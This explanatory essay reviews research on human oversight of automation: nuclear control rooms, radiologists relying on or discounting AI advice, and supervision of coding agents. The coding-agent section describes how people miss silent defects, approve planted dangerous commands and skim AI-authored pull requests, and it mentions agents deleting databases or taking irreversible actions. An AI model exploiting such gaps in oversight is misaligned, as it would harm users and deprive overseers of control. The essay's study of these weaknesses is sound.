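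A questioning attitude can improve discrimination, because people collect more evidence before they decide. But some of the NRC's advice shifts the threshold instead. Under its decision-making trait, people should show that an action is safe before they go ahead, rather than go ahead until it is proven unsafe. This will prevent some dangerous work but also delay some safe work, a trade-off that may be worthwhile in a nuclear plant.

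The NRC and INPO also want a high level of trust among staff. Such trust is compatible with a questioning attitude, since a worker who trusts her managers to respond fairly is more likely to tell them that something looks wrong.

The traits are based on past accidents and on what the workshop participants agreed. They describe how the NRC and the industry want people to behave, but do not establish how to get them to do it. In Skitka's experiment, merely ordering people to check an aid had no reliable effect, so telling staff to have a questioning attitude may not achieve much either. Giving them time to investigate an odd reading, and permission to stop work while they do, probably helps more.

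### Whether more automation makes failures harder to handle

Operators' attitudes affect how well they cope with a failure, and so can the amount of work a machine does for them. If it does more of a task, operators may perform better while it works but find it harder to take over when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall.

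In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested for this effect in a meta-analysis of 18 studies that compared different degrees of automation for the same task. Besides performance on the task, each study had to measure how people performed when the automation unexpectedly failed, or how well they knew what was going on in the system before the failure (their situation awareness). *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) summarises the design and results of the meta-analysis.

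With higher degrees of automation, people performed better and had less work as long as the automation functioned properly. But they had poorer situation awareness and performed worse when it failed. The researchers acknowledge that few of the studies tested professional operators in complex, realistic settings.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the effect with expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. Crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. Each condition had eight crews, and crews worked under more than one condition. In the failure scenarios, a valve failed to close, much as one had at Three Mile Island.

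The degree of automation did not significantly affect how well crews dealt with the valve. By the researchers' measure, crews had better situation awareness with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The researchers concluded that the model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

Wickens and colleagues, who included three of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, replied that the experiment did not properly test the lumberjack effect. Their most important objection is that the stuck valve was a fault in the plant, while the procedure system kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, such as a procedure system recommending a wrong step. If the system is working, more help from it might well make a stuck valve easier to handle.

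This is a good defence of the model, but the experiment still matters to designers. Operators have to deal with faults in pumps and valves as well as in their computers, and Jamieson and Skraaning found no sign that more automation made the crews worse at handling the pump and valve faults.

The measure of situation awareness is also open to question. It tested whether operators knew which readings were most important at a given moment, but not whether they knew what those readings were. As Wickens and colleagues point out, an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, which was the crucial mistake at Three Mile Island.

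The experiment may also have been too small to detect a difference in how crews handled the failure. If each comparison involved eight crews, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change in performance of slightly more than one standard deviation. Smaller effects, which it was more likely to miss, could still matter a great deal in a nuclear plant. Because Jamieson and Skraaning did not measure routine performance, they could not compare what crews gained from automation when everything worked with what they lost when something failed.

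The operators' own ratings supported the lumberjack effect, since they reported more of the problems that come from being "out of the loop" when the automation did more. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because the crews' measured performance had not suffered. Wickens and colleagues think the ratings deserved more weight because these questions addressed the effect most directly. People can be wrong about their own performance, as the pilots who remembered nonexistent signs of fire were, so a better test is still needed, and the ratings are a reason to run it.

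Jamieson and Skraaning also have other grounds for their scepticism. Their 2018 paper, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, lists simulator studies of automation going back to 1997. Elsewhere, they argue that designers learn more from building and testing prototypes in realistic conditions than from models that may not predict much. Wickens and colleagues object that the pair pointed out weaknesses in the studies that supported the lumberjack effect but not in those that contradicted it. Wickens and colleagues agree, however, that nobody has yet established how far the effect applies to complex workplaces.

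The evidence for the effect is therefore fairly good in the laboratory but unsettled for professional crews. Even if the effect does apply to them, that would not necessarily mean designers should automate less. As with the pilots' icing displays, the answer depends on how often the automation fails and how the harm when it fails compares with the benefit when it works.

The lumberjack effect also differs from the supposed trade-off between complacency and distrust. An operator who no longer works the controls may lose track of the plant's state whether or not she trusts the automation. Making her more suspicious would not by itself tell her the plant's state, though it might prompt her to check it.

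### Digital control rooms

Most nuclear control rooms now combine older analogue panels with computerised systems, which can show operators much more about what the automation is doing. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found that this transparency helped when the automation controlled individual components. But it did not find the same benefits in a third experiment, where the automation carried out the steps of a procedure.

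One possible reason is that a component's state is easier to display. A light showing the relief valve's actual position would have given the Three Mile Island operators the fact they lacked. When a computer works through a whole procedure, an operator also needs to know which step it has reached, why it took that step and whether the step worked. She may not take all of this in, even if the screen shows it.

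The question is especially important for small reactors, because in some designs one crew supervises several reactors at once. If the lumberjack effect applies to these crews, an automation failure could leave a few people trying to work out the state of more than one reactor.

Better evidence will have to come partly from people who have run reactors. The NRC has traditionally drawn on experiments with licensed operators at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, records of operators' simulator training, and laboratory studies of novices outside the nuclear industry. A newer NRC research programme collects data on nuclear tasks from both novices and people with operating experience. Giving both groups the same task could help show whether results from students apply to professional crews. To test the lumberjack effect properly, researchers would also have to make the automation itself fail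 in some trials, and measure how well crews perform both then and when it works.

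## Medical imaging: doctors who follow wrong AI advice and doctors who ignore good advice

The nuclear industry still needs experiments in which automation fails while professionals are using it, but medical researchers have run several. They can show radiologists real scans from past patients, add computer advice that is sometimes wrong, and compare the radiologists' answers with a biopsy result or the judgement of an expert panel. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns about both automation bias and "algorithmic aversion", in which people reject information from an algorithm.

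### Cancers that the computer left unmarked

Computer-aided detection software marks areas of a scan that may be abnormal, and the reader decides what they are. In a British trial, 50 readers judged 180 sets of mammograms (breast X-rays), once with such a tool and once without it. The tool made no significant difference to how many women with cancer they recalled for further tests or how many healthy women they recalled.

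Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, studied what readers did when the tool failed. Because the tool had missed only about 16 cancers in the trial, they put together 60 new cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the tool had missed. Some of the missed cancers had no marks, and others had marks only in the wrong place.

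Twenty readers from the trial judged these cases with the tool and recalled just 52% of the cancers. The researchers could not tell whether the tool had misled the readers or the cancers were hard to see, so they gave the same cases to 19 other readers without the tool. This group recalled 68%.

| Type of case | Correct decisions without the tool | Correct decisions with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 90% | 81% |
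| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 66% | 53% |
| Cancer, unmarked | 46% | 21% |
| Healthy, marked | 87% | 92% |
| Healthy, unmarked | 88% | 94% |

The largest difference was in omission errors on unmarked cancers. Six experienced readers later re-examined the cancers, and their answers suggested that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Of the remaining unmarked cancers, readers recalled 33% with the tool and 54% without it, so invisible cancers do not explain the gap.

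A more serious weakness is that the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random. Readers with the tool recalled fewer women of every kind, so they may have wanted more evidence before recalling anyone. Converting the percentages with the z function from signal detection theory gives a rough check. Four of the five differences are between 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations, which a slightly stricter threshold could explain. The difference for unmarked cancers is 0.7, or 0.5 without the six that were probably invisible, so the lack of marks probably reduced recalls further.

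Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers stopped searching too soon when the tool marked nothing. Others may have noticed something doubtful and taken the lack of marks as reassurance, although the tool's designers meant it to help people find abnormalities, not judge them.

Taking some reassurance from the tool's silence was reasonable. Suppose it marks 90% of cancers, as an earlier evaluation found, and leaves 27% of healthy cases unmarked, as in this experiment. Then

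odds of cancer if unmarked = odds before × 0.10 / 0.27 ≈ odds before × 0.37

odds of cancer if marked = odds before × 0.90 / 0.73 ≈ odds before × 1.2

The absence of marks is therefore much better evidence than their presence. Relying on unmarked scans could also spare healthy women unnecessary tests. If 10 of every 1,000 women screened had cancer, the tool would leave about 267 healthy women and one woman with cancer unmarked. If the differences in the table carried over to ordinary screening, readers with the tool would recall about 64 fewer healthy women and miss one more cancer for every 4,000 women screened. A warning not to rely on unmarked scans might reverse both effects, so its value would depend on whether finding one more cancer is worth about 64 needless recalls.

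The tool missed two thirds of the cancers, about twice the share it had missed in the original trial, but some readers did not notice. Ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire, and five of those ten thought the marks were more useful than in the original trial because fewer were distracting.

### Wrong suggestions and experience

Other software suggests a diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each mammogram they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

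| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures are also evidence of under-reliance, because a radiologist who gave a wrong rating when the suggestion was right must have rejected it. Inexperienced radiologists rejected about 20% of the right suggestions and corrected about 20% of the wrong ones, so their corrections are no evidence that they could tell good advice from bad. Very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5% of the wrong suggestions but rejected only about 18% of the right ones.

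Experience therefore gave some protection against bad advice without making radiologists reject more good advice. This is consistent with experienced radiologists being better at telling good advice from bad, since greater suspicion alone should have made them reject more of both. But even the most experienced group gave a wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. They may have done better than the others because they checked the suggestions more carefully or because they could read mammograms better. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how each group rated the same images without advice.

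The effect may not be the same size in hospitals. Thirty per cent of the later suggestions were wrong, and the radiologists were judging a purported AI product rather than one their hospital had chosen and tested. Some wrong ratings might also have mattered little to a patient. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors, grouped BI-RADS category 1 with 2, and 4 with 5, because the categories in each pair have similar implications for treatment. It counted trainees as showing automation bias whenever their answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion, even if they would have made the same mistake on their own.

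Experience protected readers more fully in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers each judged 20 scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the very experienced readers' steady result may partly be luck.

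*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) similarly found that wrong AI predictions affected other doctors more than radiologists. It also notes that the cases an AI gets wrong may be harder for people too. Lower accuracy on those cases may therefore be only partly due to the advice, and measuring the advice's effect requires doctors to read the same cases without it.

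### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists can also lose much of the benefit of good advice. They asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray either alone or with the patient's clinical history, an AI model's predictions, or both. The AI gave a probability for each possible abnormality. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the average opinion of five chest specialists, because many of these abnormalities have no definitive test.

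The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying its predictions. Seeing the predictions narrowed the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but did not make their estimates more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the AI did not use, reduced their error by 4%.

To measure how much weight the radiologists gave the AI, the researchers needed to know what each one thought of the same patient with and without it. One group of 33 assessed 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeat readings so that they would forget their earlier answers. Another 35 assessed 50 patients without AI and then again with it. The researchers also trained a statistical model to estimate what someone should conclude from the radiologist's own assessment and the AI's prediction together. They then fitted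 the equation

log(odds with AI) = b × log(likelihood ratio) + d × log(odds without AI)

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the AI's prediction would be if the abnormality were present than if it were absent. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would have b = 1 and d = 1. The best-fitting version gave b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own.

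Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality. The AI, using evidence she has not considered, then makes a prediction that is ten times as likely if the abnormality is present as if it is absent. She should raise her estimate to 71%, but with these weights she would raise it only to 35%.

The radiologists did worse with AI when its predictions were uncertain. Giving the predictions too little weight doesn't explain this, because even underweighted good evidence should help a little by moving the estimate in the right direction. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to a second mistake, treating the AI's prediction as independent of one's own reading. For example, a radiologist might raise her estimate after seeing a faint shadow. If the AI then gives a 40% probability because of the same shadow, she may treat this as fresh evidence and raise her estimate again.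 When the AI's predictions were between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their estimates when they should have lowered them.

The two mistakes explain how the same radiologists could underuse the AI and still be misled by it. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the assessments by their model's predictions. In the 25% where AI should have helped even a radiologist who double-counted evidence, it reduced the error by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. It increased the error by 0.042 in the 22.5% where double-counting would move the estimate in the wrong direction, and by 0.032 in the remaining 52%. These effects nearly cancel out when weighted by how often they occurred.

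The radiologists did not generally have a low opinion of the AI. They had seen its test results and 50 examples of its predictions, and only 16% of those surveyed afterwards thought it was inaccurate. But trust may still matter. In a separate experiment, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people gave AI advice too little weight, but they appeared to give it more if they believed it was more accurate.

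The exact weights depend on the researchers' estimate of what a perfect reader would conclude, so they are less certain than the finding that AI brought no improvement on average. The experiment also used an academic model from 2019 and could not show how radiologists might change after years of working with a better one.

### Whether the same people make both errors

If some doctors relied too much on AI and others too little, warning all of them against overreliance would help the first group and harm the second. A hospital would do better to base its advice to each doctor on how that doctor had handled past cases.

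Doctors differ in how often they accept AI findings. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans after a hospital system introduced AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blockage of an artery in the lungs. Some radiologists rejected about half of the embolisms the AI flagged, while others accepted almost all. Unless their patients differed greatly, it is unlikely that all of them were using the AI well.

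The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the AI was reliable, or they may have become complacent. The agreement rate alone can't show which, because radiologists can agree with wrong findings as well as right ones. When radiologists diagnosed an embolism that the AI had not flagged, neither the radiologist nor the AI found one in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. Many of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment may also have cleared some of the blockages.

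The experiments suggest that differences between doctors only partly explain why some follow wrong advice and others ignore good advice. Dratsch and colleagues found that every experience group rejected some correct suggestions and gave some wrong ratings when the suggestion was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues found that 48% of their radiologists improved with AI, and that the weight given to it varied from person to person. But in their model, the overall pattern came from radiologists giving the AI too little weight and also double-counting evidence. A radiologist who does both can follow wrong advice or ignore good advice, depending on the case.

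When the same doctor both follows wrong advice and ignores good advice, a general warning about the AI can reduce the first error but increase the second. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, the last 40 mammograms came with 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones. If a warning made a radiologist reject an extra 10% of suggestions at random, she would on average reject 2.8 more right ones and 1.2 more wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong suggestion would help only if she then found the correct rating herself.

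A more specific warning could avoid much of that drawback if the two errors occurred in different cases that doctors could tell apart. In the chest X-ray experiment, AI helped when it gave a probability close to zero and did harm when its prediction was in the middle of the range. Radiologists could see this probability, so a hospital could tell them to be careful about uncertain predictions without discouraging them from using confident ones. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that it would usually be better to leave a case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who could not see its prediction. Their calculation assumes that radiologists would keep combining the evidence as badly as they did in the experiment.

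Doctors may also benefit more from AI if they know when their own judgement is weak. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed data from the same 227 radiologists, using 15 diagnostic tasks instead of the two in Agarwal and colleagues' main analysis. Average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Radiologists tended to gain more from AI if they were less accurate without it, and also if their average confidence was closer to their actual accuracy.

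These associations were small. A one-standard-deviation difference in either characteristic was associated with a difference of 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points in the gain from AI, and the result for confidence was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. Still, it makes sense that someone who knows when she is likely to be wrong can better judge when to take advice.

The chest X-ray results suggest that the doctor or the type of case can help predict which error will occur, at least when the AI shows how confident it is. If neither predicted the error, a warning could only make doctors more reluctant to follow AI in general. A wrong BI-RADS rating or a missing mark comes with no indication of confidence, so the doctor has to find evidence of the error in the image.

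### Detection after doctors became used to AI

Warning doctors to rely less on AI assumes they can still do the work well without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined this assumption at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres introduced AI that marked possible growths on the screen but used it only on certain days, so doctors still did some examinations without it.

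The researchers compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the colonoscopies before and 22.4% after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

"Deskilling" may be the wrong name for this. The 19 doctors had an average of more than 27 years' experience, and each had done over 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months, to rule out other changes over time as the cause. The same reasoning makes it unlikely that AI eroded their skills. The researchers also suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused when the AI was off, which is more plausible. If so, the doctors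 could still have found the adenomas but were not looking as carefully.

Something other than AI may also have caused the drop. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, nearly twice as many as in the first. This was mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors might have spent less time on each examination, but the researchers had no record of how long they spent withdrawing the camera. The patients also differed slightly between the two periods, and the study included no centres without AI for comparison. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who urged caution about concluding that AI alone was responsible.

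It is also unclear how much harm the drop did. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, although these were rare enough that the study could easily have missed a change.

The possible loss must be weighed against the benefit of AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points. In their own study, the rate with AI was 25.3%, higher than the 22.4% without it in the same period but lower than the 28.4% before AI was introduced. They suggest that some trials may have exaggerated the benefit because doctors used to AI did worse when working without it. That is possible, but anything else that lowered detection in Poland after AI was introduced would produce the same pattern.

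Other evidence points the opposite way. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study "a reassuring signal". AI might train some doctors to notice growths they would otherwise overlook, while making others search less carefully when it is off. To test this, researchers could introduce AI at randomly chosen centres first and compare unaided detection there with detection at centres still waiting for it. They would also need to record how long each examination took.

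## Coding agents: approving work that has not been examined

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a goal in ordinary language, then edits files, runs commands, tests the result and tries again if the tests fail. This is a high degree of automation, because the machine both chooses the actions and carries them out. The programmer may see very little of the work before it is finished, whereas an endoscopist who uses AI still steers the camera and looks at the bowel herself.

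The user can catch a mistake before the agent acts or after it has finished. By default, Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked for the user's approval before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer, such as one to delete a folder), according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Once the work is done, the agent hands over code that the user can read, run or pass on. In a team, this is usually a pull request, a bundle of changes that a colleague should review before it joins the main code.

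Programmers who use AI tools spend less time writing code and more time judging it. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, a study that questioned developers twice, describes this as a move "from doing to supervising". Programmers know which cases they thought about when they wrote a function themselves, but when they receive one, they have to work out what it does and what it might have left out.

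### Checks that could not reveal the fault

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this. Thirty-six participants, most of whom rated their Python as intermediate, each used a coding agent for six short tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, had a silent defect for another (it broke one of the requirements but still passed the automatic checks), and visibly failed the checks for the third, with a comment explaining the problem.

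Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The work had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it over, but the researchers had told them that these checks covered only basic functions.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was almost as high for missed defects (4.12) as for resolved ones (4.30).

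In 65 of the 71 tasks (91.5%), they checked the code at least once beyond the compulsory check. The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example provided | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different fault | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
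| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Resolved the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant saw no evidence of the defect. When participants produced such evidence, they usually understood it and fixed the code.

One of the tasks shows why a check can be useless. The agent had to write code that totals a gym member's charges, adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and leaving out cancelled charges. The defective version ignored refunds. Suppose a participant tries three tests:

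| Test | Total from correct code | Total from defective code |
|---|---|---|
| An approved charge of $40 | $40 | $40 |
| An approved charge of $40 and a cancelled charge of $15 | $40 | $40 |
| An approved charge of $40 and a refund of $40 | $0 | $40 |

The second test is sensible because cancelled charges are a likely source of mistakes. But correct and defective code produce the same results on the first two tests, so neither result should change her estimate of whether refunds work. The valve light at Three Mile Island had the same flaw. Running the first two tests repeatedly could make her feel more certain without exposing the defect. The third test would expose it immediately, and she could also find it by reading the code.

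Nine of 12 participants resolved the refund defect, the easiest of the six. Only one resolved the hardest, which was in code meant to merge overlapping classes in the same room. The code also merged back-to-back classes, so a class ending at ten o'clock was merged with one starting at ten. To catch this, a participant had to think of testing back-to-back classes. Average confidence on this task was still 4.08.

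Complacency explains some of these failures, particularly the six in which people relied on checks they knew to be incomplete. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to deserve more effort. But many of the others tried to check the work in ways that could not have succeeded. Their problem was poor discrimination between sound and faulty work, and a general warning to be suspicious would not have shown them that they needed to try a refund.

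Programming skill seems to have helped. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Successful participants also took longer, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 for those who missed the defect. They probably spent some of the extra time fixing it. They also went without typing for a larger share of the time, 62% compared with 43%, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who measured supervision by clicks and keystrokes could therefore rate the better supervisors as less active.

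Participants resolved 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They did extra checks equally often in both rounds, but recognised the defect in 31% of first-round tasks and 54% of second-round tasks. Between rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done. Learning about a missed defect may have taught them what to look for, much as practice with failures helped the students in Berlin, but the participants had also practised the tasks more by then. One participant began to suspect a "trap in the questions" after failing a task that had seemed to go well, and that kind of suspicion may not carry over to ordinary work.

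### Vigilance after a visible failure

A visible failure may make people more careful. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. One said that discovering a made-up citation "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to verify things.

The experiment suggests that such alertness may not last. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the difficulty of each task. But the second group had only six people, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

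Fading alertness also cannot fully explain a rate as low as 9%. Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If a failure makes people more careful only temporarily, the rate should then fall back towards 39%, not far below it. Chance, or weaker programmers among the six, probably accounts for part of the drop. Across all tasks, participants did no better after a visible failure than before one.

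The Berlin students who saw an early wrong diagnosis stayed careful for much longer, through 20 correct ones. They could repeat much the same check for every diagnosis, so a habit formed after the first failure remained useful. But each new piece of code can go wrong in its own way, so even an alert programmer has to work out which case to test. The visible failures may also have taught participants to depend on the automatic checks, since these had caught the problem. The experiment was not designed to test either explanation.

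### Approving almost everything

Permission requests let people stop a bad action before it happens, but people rarely refuse them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of requests, and calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

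A high approval rate by itself is weak evidence of carelessness. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect supervisor would approve 99.9% of all requests. To judge whether users are careless, we need to know what they do when a request is dangerous.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

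Someone who refused 3% of requests at random, in line with the approval rate among real users, would stop 3% of the dangerous ones. The testers apparently did better, but not by much. The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue. However, each tester saw only one dangerous request, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have worked differently from the start.

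The testers also had no code of their own to lose, which could have made them less careful than real users. And Anthropic published the results in support of a product change that replaced most permission requests with an automated check, which the company says blocked 89% of the same commands.

Even for a real user, approving without reading can be a reasonable choice. Suppose that reading a request properly takes ten seconds and that one in 5,000 is dangerous. She would spend nearly 14 hours reading for each dangerous request, which would be worthwhile only if the harm she prevented outweighed the time she spent. An unwanted change to a scratch file would do far too little harm to justify that time, while the loss of a company's database could do more than enough. If both kinds of request look alike and arrive in the same stream, she has to read all of them to find the few that matter.

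Users reject 3% of Claude Code's commands but, according to Anthropic, 39% of the plans it presents for approval. A single level of trust in the agent cannot easily explain this difference. A plan is easier than a command to compare with what the user wanted, and rejecting it early can save a lot of work. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% does not show that they are good at finding mistakes in plans.

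### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Many users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. People with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic interprets the two changes together as a shift in supervision, from new users who approve each step and so seldom need to interrupt, to experienced users who let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company believes this indicates "some form of active monitoring".

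Giving up individual approvals could well improve supervision. If people catch as few dangerous commands as the testers did, they lose little protection by doing so and can focus instead on whether the agent is solving the right problem. An experienced user may also recognise sooner that the work is going wrong.

But interruptions would probably rise when people stop approving each step, even if they watched no more closely than before. Someone who approves each step can stop a mistake by refusing the next request. Without requests, she has to interrupt instead. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, Anthropic's model classified 32% as supplying missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when people had received enough help to carry on alone.

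The averages may also combine users who approve everything and look away with users who watch closely and interrupt often. People who reach 750 sessions are unlikely to be typical of those who start, so the figures do not establish that individuals changed in this way. Even among experienced users, about 91% of turns ran without an interruption.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. A good supervisor has less reason to step in when the agent makes fewer mistakes, so neither a rise nor a fall in interventions reliably measures how well people supervise.

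Interrupting is also a poor substitute for approval when an action cannot be undone. If an agent deletes a database, a user who notices ten seconds later may be too late. Such actions seem uncommon. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agent actions taken through its public API were irreversible, though it classified them using a model that lacked a full record of what happened afterwards.

Rates of approval and interruption alone cannot show whether experienced users are complacent. To find out, researchers could record when a harmful action occurred in a session without approvals and when the user stopped it.

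### More code than reviewers can read

If nobody approves the individual steps, reviewing the finished work becomes more important. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to review at a software company, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by pull requests merged per engineer. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

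The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. About half of all pull requests were still approved without a comment, so the typical reviewer approved roughly twice as many this way as before.

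It would be easy to conclude that reviewers had become complacent, but their total effort apparently did not fall. The number of reviews with comments changed by a factor of about

3.1 × 0.21 / 0.39 ≈ 1.7

which is slightly more than the growth in reviewers. He and colleagues found that the median reviewer went on writing comments in about three reviews a month. People were examining as much code as before, but it was a smaller part of what the company produced.

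Reviewers also did not seem to be more lenient with AI-authored work. Pull requests labelled as AI-authored were no less likely to receive a human review than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. On the same comparison, they received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. The label was the company's own, and the labelled pull requests might have differed in other ways, such as complexity.

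The effect on quality is uncertain. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse. But people reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and that can take longer than the study could observe. A reviewer who approved without commenting may also have read the code closely and found nothing wrong. And because the company judged success by merged pull requests, reviewers had a reason to approve quickly whatever they thought of the AI.

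In a survey with 239 valid responses, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that 77.8% reported having more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common in their projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in public AI projects, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such a trace. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors may have caused it.

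People still read AI-written code when they have time. In a study of programmers working on creative tasks, *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), 11 of the 16 who left the coding to AI then examined the result by hand. They had more time for checking because the AI had helped them finish the earlier stages faster.

Checking AI output takes effort. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help increased people's mental workload when they were trying to understand code, regardless of the code's size or their experience. They still had to understand the code and also compare the AI's explanation with their own. Dissanayake and colleagues cite *When Help Hurts* (2026), by Guangrui Fan and colleagues, on how repeated verification can add to mental load and fatigue.

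Feeling responsible can also add to the load. One practitioner interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) described going through the results line by line because "I'm accountable for it". Accountability also made pilots check automation more, but a reviewer with twice as many pull requests cannot keep checking them all line by line without spending more time on review.

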